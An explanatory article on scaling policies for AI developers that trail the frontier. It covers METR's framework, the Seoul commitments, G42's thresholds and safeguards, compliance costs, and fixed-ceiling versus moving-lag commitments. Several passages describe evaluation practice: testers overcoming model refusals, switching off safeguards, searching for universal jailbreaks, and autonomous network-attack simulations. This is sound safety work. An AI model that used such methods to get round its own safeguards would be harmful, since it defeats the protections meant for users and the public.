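# Responsible scaling commitments for AI developers who do not aim at the frontier

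## What scaling policies are and which developers trail the frontier

A scaling policy is a published document in which an AI developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. It is also called a responsible scaling policy, preparedness framework, frontier safety policy or safety framework. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025) describes two parts of such a policy. The developer first defines the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to continue building or releasing a model without new safeguards. It then commits to adding those safeguards once a model meets the conditions, or to stopping if the safeguards fall short. Most policies express the conditions as capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards, such as the ability to give real help with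 a biological weapon. These thresholds are a proxy for risk, because the developer measures what a model can do and presumes the risk from that.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote the first scaling policies for their own models, which were among the most capable in the world. Many other companies and institutes build weaker models, and people disagree about whether those developers need the same kind of policy, a simpler one or none.

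### The five components

The idea goes back to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a post of September 2023. METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and at the time it went by the name ARC Evals. It listed five components of a good policy, and the post also supplies an example for each:

- Limits are the observations that would make further scaling unsafe, such as a model that can walk a would-be terrorist through a biology protocol in detail.
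- Protections are the safeguards a developer needs in order to contain the danger, such as security good enough to keep thieves away from the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work).
- Evaluation is the procedure for catching early warning signs, such as regular tests of whether a model can acquire resources and make copies of itself.
- Response is what the developer does when a model passes a limit and protections can't catch up quickly, such as pausing further development.
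- Accountability covers how staff and outsiders can tell whether the developer is keeping its word, such as a duty to tell employees, the board and state authorities when it carries on scaling although this is no longer safe.

METR gave the example of a model that could give strong help with a biological weapon. The developer would have to ensure that no user inside or outside the company could get that help and that nobody could steal the weights. If it couldn't keep users from getting that help, it would have to keep the model out of use, even internally. If it couldn't prevent theft, it would have to secure the weights as well as it could and build no further models with that ability until its security improved. For the most extreme capabilities, such as automating AI research, METR thought a policy might call for an indefinite pause.

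A developer that releases its model weights openly cannot meet the second condition, because it cannot protect weights from theft if anyone can download them. Under METR's scheme, it therefore could not openly release a model with that ability.

Scaling policies are conditional, which METR saw as their main attraction. People who want a moratorium on AI and people who think it is too early to worry can both agree to "stop if the tests show danger", provided the tests are accurate. A developer with a weak model would have to pay for testing but would not expect to stop. METR acknowledged that the science of these tests was very new and that nobody could be sure of building ones that catch real warnings without constant false alarms. It also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not offer them as a substitute for regulation.

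METR also worried that the policies could make things worse if cautious developers slow down and incautious ones don't. It therefore suggested an escape clause. A developer that finds the risk from others' scaling unacceptable, and has exhausted other ways of preventing it, may in some scenarios continue scaling if it openly admits that its own scaling is no longer safe. This clause makes most sense for a company near the lead.

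METR defined "scaling" as raising capabilities "beyond what's been seen before". On a strict reading of that definition, a developer that trails the field never scales. But METR said a policy should also cover better tools, prompting and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), and many small developers do these things to models that others built.

METR wrote at the end of the post that it had designed the five components mostly for major developers who seek to push the frontier, and that it thought developers who are not pushing it could adopt much simpler policies.

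### Rank and danger

The frontier is the capability level of the most capable AI models that exist at a given date, whether or not they are on sale. For example, in April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete cyberattack tools by itself, and restricted access to it to give trusted defenders a head start, according to a paper by the company's own researchers (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). A developer is behind the frontier if its best model is clearly less capable than the leading models, whether by choice or for lack of resources.

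A developer's position behind the frontier can be a very poor guide to how much harm someone could do with its model.

One example is Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released on July 16, 2026. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested its hacking skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) ranks it "significantly below" the newest frontier models. The testers gave it 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The testers also ran it on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi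 K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models.

However, Kimi K3 completed the entire attack in one of its ten attempts. The testers concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it and gives it a way in.

Three months earlier, finishing this simulation had been a frontier result. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and averaged 22 steps. The institute described what Mythos Preview could do to real networks in almost the same words it later used for Kimi K3. So Kimi K3, which ranked far down the field in July, could at least occasionally do what no model had done before April.

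One success in ten is weak evidence. The simulation also has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so neither verdict extends to well-guarded networks. But a firm with a badly guarded network is no safer from Kimi K3 because other models are better at hacking. Kimi K3 may even be a greater threat to it than the higher-ranked US models, because Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, whereas the testers switched off the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability.

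A developer's rank can also change within months and differ between measures. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Moonshot itself said Kimi K3 trailed the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but claimed better results than some of them at particular jobs, such as rebuilding software projects from scratch. In October, its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a widely used index of general capability, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Any commitment that depends on being "behind" therefore has to specify a date and a measure.

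### Who trails, and why

Developers trail for different reasons, which affects what one can reasonably ask of them. The kinds below overlap.

Start-ups such as Moonshot mostly trail the frontier because they have less money and fewer chips, and they generally want to catch up. Moonshot is pursuing the lead in general ability but has tried to limit its models' dangerous cyber capabilities. It removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the stated aim of not publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. This was only partly successful. On the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions, but it still beat its predecessor.

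Open-weight laboratories release their models' parameters for anyone to download, run and modify. Moonshot is one, but the clearest 2026 case is Z.ai, a Chinese company formerly known as Zhipu. CAISI (2026) judged its GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. The gap was shorter in hacking, where GLM-5.2 resembled Anthropic's four-month-old Opus 4.6. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the next version, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in hacking. Fasano and colleagues, who work for a competitor, likened GLM-5.3's ability to build complete attacks to that of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of that ability.

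Unlike closed developers, these laboratories can't take a release back. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban accounts and repair safeguards. Once a laboratory publishes a model's weights, it has little power to do any of this, and users can remove the safeguards. A mistake about a model's danger is therefore more serious at these laboratories than at a closed developer of the same rank.

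National and regional companies include Naver in South Korea, G42 in Abu Dhabi and Mistral AI in France. Their governments may want a capable domestic model even if it is not the best in the world, so trailing the frontier need not be a failure for these companies.

Some large firms build cheaper models alongside another main business. Xiaomi, for example, is best known for its phones but also makes MiMo-V2.6-Pro, one of the models that Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook in October. A firm of this size will find it hard to argue that it can't afford safety tests.

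That excuse is stronger for non-profit research groups. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, for example, publishes its Olmo language models together with the training data and code, so that other researchers can study how such models are made. The purpose of the work is openness, so a policy that required keeping the weights secret would defeat it.

The last group is developers of specialised scientific models. The Arc Institute's Evo 2, for example, was trained on DNA sequences and would barely register in a ranking by general ability, but such a ranking is a very poor measure of biological risk. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the frontier, accounts for this by making any model specially trained on chemical or biological data ineligible for the lighter regime, however low its scores.

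### The Seoul commitments

The largest attempt so far to bring such developers under scaling policies came at the AI Seoul Summit. On May 21, 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI signed. So did Cohere, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body in the United Arab Emirates that publishes its language models openly.

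Zhipu was at first the only Chinese signatory. Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the absence of other Chinese companies conspicuous, since the voluntary commitments were meant to create a floor that the whole industry could agree on. Four more companies joined in February 2025, and MLex (2025) described a mixed group: Nvidia, mainly a chip designer; Magic, a Californian company trying to reach artificial general intelligence by automating research and code; MiniMax, a Chinese maker of character-based chatbots and other models; and 01.ai, a Chinese specialist in open-source language models. Moonshot and Xiaomi are not among the twenty signatories. Pistillo notes that 17 Chinese developers had separately made similar commitments, which included defining "safety risk baselines".

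Every original signatory promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The full text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs, and METR's five components are easy to find in them. The companies undertook to:

- assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training (evaluation);
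- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, and explain how they chose them (limits);
- state which safeguards will keep risks below those thresholds, including security for unreleased weights (protections);
- follow a set process if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" (response);
- assign responsibility inside the company, report publicly on how they carry all this out, and explain what part outsiders play (accountability).

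In the remaining paragraph, companies promise to keep investing in their ability to do these things. The duty to report exempts sensitive commercial information, but companies should still share the details with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

Naver and Cohere made the same commitments as OpenAI, but the text ends by limiting those commitments to "frontier AI", defined as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Taken literally, the commitments cover none of the models of a company that is clearly behind. The company must still publish a framework, but it doesn't have to apply the framework until it catches up. The definition doesn't specify how close a model must come to the best ones to "match" them, and it excludes specialised scientific models.

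The signatories also tied the scope of their duties to a model's rank, which shifts with every new release, but based the thresholds on severe harm, which doesn't depend on how other models perform. Had Moonshot signed, it could have argued that the commitments did not cover Kimi K3 because the model was "significantly below" the frontier, even though it could break into a poorly defended network.

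The two governments probably did not want so narrow a reading. In the UK government's official announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, ministers expected each of the 16 companies to publish a framework. Several trailing developers did so, and G42, Naver, Cohere and Magic are among the twelve companies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). G42 set thresholds for biological and cyber threats much as the leaders do, while Cohere concentrated on malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, had signalled this focus in Seoul, where he wanted to prioritise the risks "most likely to create problems".

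### Four answers

Four proposals now compete for what a developer behind the frontier should commit to:

1. It should adopt a full scaling policy, with all five of METR's components, whatever its rank.
2. It should promise to stay well behind the frontier, either under a fixed ceiling (a stated capability level that it will not exceed, whatever others do) or at a moving lag (a stated time or margin behind the best existing model).
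3. It should run light, cheap tests on its models and adopt a full policy once a trigger, such as a benchmark score, shows that they are no longer far behind.
4. It should make no scaling commitment at all, and instead meet the product safety standards and legal duties that apply to what it sells.

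## The case for a full scaling policy at every developer

On this view, any company that trains capable general-purpose models should adopt all five of METR's components, even if ten other companies have better models.

The British and South Korean governments acted on a similar view in Seoul, when they asked Naver and Cohere for the same kind of document they requested from OpenAI. Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk, also come close to this view. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) marked all twelve published policies against the same 65 criteria and made no allowance for a company's size or rank.

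The argument starts from the premise that a capability threshold measures what a model can do, regardless of how it ranks against other models. A model that can guide a beginner through making a pathogen can do so whether it is the best in the world or the twentieth best. Kimi K3 has already illustrated this for hacking.

A scaling policy can also take longer to put in place than a developer takes to release its next model. G42 planned to spend the first six months of its policy on governance, basic security and defining capabilities. It set aside months six to twelve for safeguards, monitoring and red-teaming (deliberate attacks that look for weaknesses), and left further improvements until after the first year. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro only three months after Kimi K3. If it had started G42's programme on the day it released Kimi K3, it would have been halfway through the first phase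 when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out.

Some safeguards also have to exist before the dangerous model does. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy for a hypothetical frontier developer, requires the company to have strong protection against theft before it develops a model that could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons capable of killing more than 100 people. A company that starts hiring a security team only after tests show that capability has started too late.

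Companies can also copy from published policies. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best provision that any of the twelve companies had on each criterion. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. The gap between the combined score and the median is widest in governance, at 75% against 20%. Governance includes measures such as a named executive responsible for risk, an internal audit and regular reports to the board. A small company can copy these even if it lacks the skill to test models for knowledge of bioweapons.

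It is less certain that companies learn from each other in this way. Stelling and colleagues cite research in which AI companies responded to public ratings, but they also found policies that became weaker when revised, without a clear justification.

### G42's framework, step by step

Among the smaller developers, G42 has the most complete published policy. It scored 24% in SaferAI's ranking, placing third of twelve, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind, and it came second to Anthropic on governance. That result deserves some suspicion because SaferAI helped G42 write the policy, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. METR also helped G42 write it.

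G42's framework starts with two thresholds, which METR quotes in its comparison of company policies. A model reaches the biological threshold if it enables someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, or if it helps to design new biological weapons that could do substantially more damage. It reaches the cyber threshold if it automates powerful attacks on "unsecured or secured targets" in a way that could cause critical damage. Including unsecured targets matters a lot for a trailing developer, because a model like Kimi K3 might already reach the threshold, depending on what counts as critical damage. G42 says it may later add thresholds for autonomous operation and advanced manipulation.

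G42 then screens each model on public and in-house benchmarks for the danger in question. Under the framework, G42 presumes that a model is below the threshold if it scores lower on the relevant public benchmarks than another organisation's model that testers have found to be definitively below the threshold.

This is a sensible and common way to save money. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body, calls the same method "relative capability assessments". It also makes the shortcut depend on how dangerous models are, not on how they rank. G42 can't clear a model by showing that it is weaker than the best model in the world, because the best model may be over the threshold. METR's specimen policy notes that in 2025 the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think were already treating those models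 as if they might have reached their biological thresholds. G42 therefore has to compare its models with older or weaker ones, and the shortcut will stop working once its models become more capable than those.

G42's approach is weak because it requires only that a model score lower than a reference model (an already tested model used for comparison). METR's specimen policy also lets a developer rely on a reference model, but the developer must know well how that model works, for example through access to its weights and training details. It must also have looked for new ways in which its own model could cause harm and found none. If the reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another or do the full assessment. These conditions matter because, as METR warns, benchmark scores do not translate clearly into real-world harm. An error could also be permanent,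 because G42 assigns models with minimal dangerous abilities to its lowest security level, and its summary of the framework allows for open release at that level.

If the screening can't rule out a dangerous ability, G42 moves on to in-depth evaluation. This includes elicitation, which means trying to bring out everything a model can do. G42 lists prompt engineering, fine-tuning and giving the model tools. It also tries to overcome refusals, because a model that declines to answer looks harmless even if it knows the answer. G42 may also test a model in the language it was built for, such as Arabic or Hindi. This is a useful idea from a regional developer, because a model could refuse a question in English but answer it in Hindi.

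The results determine which safeguards the model needs. G42 has four levels for deployment, which concern what users can get out of the model, and four for security, which concern theft:

| Level | Deployment | Security |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic safeguards, nothing new on account of catastrophic risk | Nothing new on account of catastrophic risk |
| 2 | Even a determined user cannot reliably get weapons advice or automate powerful cyberattacks | Criminals, terrorists and state-sponsored groups are highly unlikely to obtain the weights |
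| 3 | Withstands sophisticated attempts at misuse | Withstands concerted attempts at theft with state support |
| 4 | Withstands concerted attempts at misuse with state support | Withstands concerted attempts at theft with state support |

As written, the top two security levels in G42's policy are almost the same. G42 has also left the upper half of the scheme unfinished, and says it will define a more advanced threshold, with level 3 safeguards, for example, once a model reaches the current one. This works if capabilities rise in small steps, but a model that jumped well past the first threshold would arrive before G42 had written the rules for it.

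Under its rules for stopping, G42 must restrict a model's deployment if it can't achieve the level of deployment safeguards the model needs, and must pause further development of capabilities if it can't achieve the level of security. The security rule is stricter because thieves can take a model even if nobody has released it.

A Frontier AI Governance Board oversees all this. Its members, all G42 staff, are the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the Head of Responsible AI, the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel. They review the company's most capable models, investigate possible breaches and report serious ones to the executive committee. When it announced the framework, G42 also promised annual external reviews and a transparency report.

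### What the other small developers leave out

In the December 2025 version of its comparison, METR checks each of the twelve policies for nine elements. G42's policy has all nine, Magic's has seven, Naver's has five and Cohere's has four.

| Element | G42 | Magic | Naver | Cohere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Security for model weights | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
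| Safeguards on deployment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conditions for halting deployment | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Conditions for halting development | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Full elicitation in tests | Yes | No | No | No |
| Timing and frequency of tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Accountability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Process for updating the policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The most worrying gap is the lack of a commitment to elicitation in three of the four policies. Trailing developers need this commitment more than anyone, because their whole case for lighter treatment rests on low test scores. A model can score low because it is weak or because testers didn't try hard to draw out its capabilities, and without the commitment an outsider can't tell which.

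The missing thresholds matter nearly as much. Naver promises to deploy a system only if its safeguards have proven effective, but it has not said which dangerous abilities would require stronger safeguards. Cohere has neither thresholds nor conditions for stopping, which fits its focus on everyday product harms. It is hard to imagine a test result that would oblige either company to do anything specific.

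The "No" for Magic seems a little harsh, because its policy requires safeguards before wide release once its tests detect a dangerous ability, which is close to a condition for halting deployment. But Magic put off most of that testing until its models passed a coding benchmark.

Company size explains less of this than one might expect. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 include all nine elements. Some companies much richer than G42 include fewer. Nvidia has five and xAI has six, one fewer than Magic. Including an element is a low bar, though. One policy with all nine scored only 24% in SaferAI's more detailed marking, while Magic's scored 11%, Naver's 10% and Cohere's 8%.

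The table shows the policies as they stood at the end of 2025. At about that time, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, listed revisions by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind but none by these four companies. G42's website still offered its framework in May 2026 with no mention of a new version. Anthropic, by contrast, has gone from version 2.2 to version 3.4, according to METR's current list. Part of the burden of adopting a policy is the work of keeping it up to date.

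### What a full policy costs

Published cost estimates are scarce and old. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated what a draft of the European law would cost developers of general-purpose models. The memo assumed five full-time staff for three months per model, at San Francisco salaries. If an employee costs $300,000 a year including overheads, that comes to about $375,000 a model. But this estimate covers a draft law rather than a scaling policy, and it dates from a time when only the first scaling policies existed.

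METR's sample policy is a better guide to the work involved, although it gives no prices. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. Each testing team needs people with a relevant doctorate or publications, experience designing such tests, or at least three years' work in the field. The developer repeats light tests each time effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) doubles, and does a full assessment before release. Testers also need a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests, and engineers to fix problems that would artificially lower its scores.

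Suppose a developer covers only the two risks that G42 covers and hires six people: two specialists for each risk, an engineer to run the tests, and someone to manage the policy. At $300,000 each, they would cost $1.8 million a year.

Elicitation also adds computing costs. Under METR's sample policy, testers run an AI agent until its performance levels off or until it has cost as much as a skilled human would charge for the same task. For a hacking challenge that takes an expert eight hours at $100 an hour, the limit is $800 per attempt. Fifty such challenges with five attempts each would cost at most $200,000. A developer far behind the frontier could spend less, because METR allows simpler elicitation for models that are much less capable or were trained with much less computation.

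The basic programme might cost about $2 million a year, not including outside testers. That is a trivial sum for Xiaomi, but a non-profit research group would have to employ six fewer researchers to pay for it.

The costs rise steeply once a model gets near a threshold. Under METR's specimen policy, for example, a developer releasing a model that reaches the biological threshold must first show that thousands of hours of red-teaming have not produced a universal jailbreak (a single trick that gets round all the safeguards). At $100 an hour, 3,000 hours of red-teaming adds $300,000, which a developer whose models stay weak never has to pay.

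Weight security could be the largest cost of a full scaling policy. METR's specimen policy requires the third level on a security scale devised by RAND, an American research institute. That level is meant to stop most malicious attackers. But the security requirements apply only to a model that matches or exceeds every open-weight model on the market, since a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than one anyone can download. Because open-weight models as strong as Kimi K3.1 Pro are available, most trailing developers would not have to pay for this security.

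The exemption works badly for specialised models. A biology model may be far weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro overall but better at designing viruses than anything available for download. Its developer should compare it with other biology models.

All of these numbers are rough. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, an analysis from the Washington think tank AEI, found estimates of compliance costs so unreliable that it tried asking chatbots to act as compliance officers instead. The costs may also fall. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* argues that AI systems will be able to run evaluations, compile reports and watch for safety incidents. That would help small developers most, because they have the fewest people to do this work by hand.

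### Promises a small company cannot keep

A small developer could write a full policy in an afternoon by copying from METR's templates, but the policy would be much harder to carry out. A company with no biologists can't judge whether its model gives real help with a pathogen, and a company with one overworked security engineer can't keep out a foreign intelligence service, even if its policy requires level 4 security.

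An empty policy may be worse than none, because it may make customers and governments less vigilant. Stelling and colleagues graded the documents as written and warn that companies may not follow through. They cite xAI, a rich company, which released Grok 4 without a model card although its policy promised to share evaluation results. Smaller developers have more often published nothing. The study lists six Seoul signatories that had not produced the framework they promised, all of them behind the frontier: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

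The law could make overpromising expensive. In California, the commitments in a large frontier developer's framework are legally binding, according to METR's *Frontier AI Regulations*, and Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation. A small developer outside the law's scope does not face that penalty, but if it expects to come under the law as it grows, it has a reason to promise only what it can do.

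Defenders of full policies can answer that a trailing developer usually has a fairly easy claim to prove, that its system is too weak to cause a catastrophe even if it tried. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) describe a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The simplest kind rests on this claim of weakness. Their sketch includes a margin for a year of improvements in prompting and tools, and the developer has to write a new case once that margin is used up. They had frontier systems in mind but thought the method might also suit biological design tools. They also report a long-standing criticism from other industries that safety cases can give false assurance because they are hard to write and review well.

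A developer also does not have to do its own testing. Under SaferAI's marking scheme, a company without strong internal tests can still get full marks by commissioning good ones from outsiders. G42's shortcut already relies on other people's tests. One thorough assessment of a reference model can serve every developer whose models are weaker, provided the testers publish enough detail for a comparison. Governments can also help, since the British and American institutes that examined Kimi K3 have the hacking ranges and staff that a start-up lacks. For an open-weight model, though, the developer needs the results before release, while it can still decide not to release the weights.

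Some duties remain with the company. Outside testers can find that a model has passed a threshold, but they can't guard its weights or watch its users for misuse. They also can't hold back a release unless the company gives them a veto.

Qualified testers are also scarce. METR has run its pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and a small developer would have to compete with such companies for the same few experts. METR's sample policy allows a developer to go ahead without a qualified evaluator if it cannot find one despite early efforts, such as a public call open for 20 business days, but the developer must then treat its own results as less certain and leave a larger safety margin.

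## The case for committing to stay well behind the frontier

A developer that can't find qualified testers could make a simpler promise not to release a model until other companies' models have been at least as capable for some time. It would check this by running a few benchmarks and comparing its scores with published ones. One engineer could probably do this, whereas even the basic version of a full policy might take six people. The developer also gives up little at first, because it is already behind the frontier.

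The main argument for the commitment is that a model well behind the frontier adds no new dangerous capability to the world. If a rival's model has been on sale for a year and can do everything the new model can, people who want help with an attack could already get it from the rival's model. This assumes that the older model is about as easy to misuse, which may be false if the new one has open weights.

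Such a promise also offers some protection against unforeseen dangers. G42's policy has thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks because those are the dangers the company had in mind. If AI turns out to be dangerous in some other way, the problem will probably appear first in the leading models, whose developers have more testers and far more users to notice it. A developer a year behind would have a good chance of hearing about it before its own models could cause it.

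Defenders also get more time. When Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, it published a 244-page system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks), according to *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication. Any developer approaching Mythos Preview's level can read the card for free. But the head start Anthropic gave defenders lasts only until another developer catches up, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack about three months later. If Moonshot had promised to stay a year behind, defenders might have had another nine months before its models could do this.

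The promise would also fill a gap in the leading companies' policies. In February 2026 Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a potentially catastrophic model. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), the company will now do so only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". A trailing developer that copied this rule would never have to delay a model, because it has no lead.

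### Fixed ceilings and moving lags

Suppose a developer has chosen a test. Let S(t) be the score of its best model at time t, and F(t) the best score that any model in the world has achieved by then. The developer can promise to stay behind in two ways:

- Under a fixed ceiling C, S(t) ≤ C at all times, whatever other developers do.
- Under a moving lag of L months, S(t) ≤ F(t − L), so the developer's best model today can be no better than the world's best model was L months ago.

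FrontierMath Tier 4 is a good example of how far these limits can drift apart. It is the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Suppose one developer promised a 14-month lag and another promised never to exceed 5%:

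| Date | Best score in the world, F(t) | Limit under a 14-month lag | Limit under a fixed ceiling of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | 97.6% | F(July 2025), about 5% | 5% |
| November 2027 | At least 97.6% | F(September 2026), 97.6% | 5% |

In September 2026 the two promises have the same effect. Fourteen months later, the developer with the moving lag may release a model as good at this kind of mathematics as GPT-6 Astra, while the other developer is still limited to 5%.

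A moving lag therefore postpones a danger without preventing it. If the leading models become able to design a pandemic virus, a developer committed to a 14-month lag is allowed to release a model with the same ability 14 months later, whether or not anyone has found a defence by then. A fixed ceiling set below that ability would permanently rule out such a release.

But a fixed ceiling costs a developer more sales every year. The developer with the 5% limit would soon be selling a product that nobody wants for difficult mathematics, and would have a growing incentive to drop its promise. A moving lag lets a developer keep roughly the same place in the market.

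A developer could address this by committing to a moving lag behind the frontier for general ability and a fixed ceiling for dangerous skills. Most customers pay for help with code or documents and would not need a model skilled in virology. But dangerous skills are hard to separate from useful ones. METR expected in 2023 that the ability to help with biological weapons would come alongside very useful abilities, such as helping with medical research. Moonshot's attempt to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills only partly succeeded, which suggests the same difficulty.

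A developer could also state its lag in points instead of months, so that S(t) ≤ F(t) − M. This works badly on a test like FrontierMath. With a margin of 20 points, the limit would have been 77.6% in September 2026, which is hardly well behind the frontier. In July 2025 it would have been minus 15%, so the developer could not have released any model.

The example also shows a weakness in relying on one benchmark. Epoch AI has declared Tier 4 saturated, meaning that the best models' scores are too high to distinguish between them. From November 2027, the 14-month lag would allow a score of 97.6%, which would barely limit the developer. Epoch AI also revised the problem set between the two dates, so the 5% and 97.6% scores are not strictly comparable.

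A moving lag also works only if at least one developer keeps advancing without having made the promise. If every developer kept to a 14-month lag, nobody could beat the best score of 14 months ago and F would stop rising, which would amount to a global moratorium.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed something close to a fixed ceiling on capability for the leading companies. *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he wants them all to publish their models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and to agree on limits that they will not cross until safety monitoring catches up. Lower perplexity is better. On OpenAI's test, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 (on a logarithmic scale), GPT-4 about 0.91 and the newest models below 0.8. A trailing developer could therefore promise never to go below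 0.9, for example.

A developer can calculate perplexity during training, long before there is a product to test. But perplexity usually measures the base model, before the further training and tools that turn it into a capable agent. A developer could therefore stay within its perplexity limit and still make its models much more dangerous.

### Developers that held back

The best-known case of a company holding back is Anthropic's, although it was hardly a trailing developer at the time. It trained the first version of Claude in 2022, when it had about 50 employees. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, chief executive Dario Amodei decided not to release the chatbot because he wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. The race began anyway when OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later.

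Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that the company had started to deploy the model now that the gap between Claude and the best public systems was smaller. It does not specify how small the gap had to be, how Anthropic had measured it, or whether Claude was still ahead when it came out.

People disagree about whether Anthropic had promised more than this. Some outsiders who talked to Amodei in those years came away believing the company would release only second-best models and wait for others to move first. At least one person who later joined Anthropic remembers a looser strategy of thinking carefully about each release. In March 2024 the company released Claude 3, which TIME described as by some measures the most capable system then available to the public. Whether that broke a promise depends on what was said in private conversations, which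 nobody can now check.

According to NDTV, Amodei said on a podcast in 2026 that the delay had lost Anthropic its chance to lead the market. But the company had held back only its releases. It had already built the model and kept using it for safety research, so a promise about public products would not have limited what it could train.

Anthropic has also made the most developed argument against staying far behind. In *Core views*, it gave four reasons why safety research needs large models:

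- The most serious problems may arise only in systems close to human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to criticise its own answers against written principles.
- Researchers need to see how safety properties change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will probably have to come from large models.

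If the most cautious researchers only ever worked with systems far behind the frontier, the company wrote, vital research would slow down dramatically.

This argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now. A developer a year behind in late 2026 can study models far more capable than any that existed when Anthropic wrote it, including models that find and exploit software flaws by themselves. But some problems appear only in the newest models, and a developer that promises to stay behind relies on others to discover them.

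Anthropic has another reason for wanting to lead, which it calls the "race to the top". It hopes that showing responsible practices are possible will put pressure on other companies to adopt them. For example, Amodei asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei himself admits a company can do this from second place. A company in twentieth place would have more trouble, because few recruits would turn down OpenAI to work there.

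Moonshot aims not to extend the frontier of cyber capability, which is a much narrower form of restraint. In the notation above, this is a moving lag on hacking tests with L = 0. The company can match the most dangerous existing model and still meet this aim, and it has set no limit on general ability.

### Microsoft's "off-frontier" strategy

Microsoft is the clearest case of a rich company that decided to trail the frontier. In April 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, told CNBC that Microsoft was building models "three or six months behind" the best ones (NBC San Diego, *Microsoft AI chief Suleyman sees advantage in building models*, 2025). He called this "off-frontier" and described the plan as playing "a very tight second".

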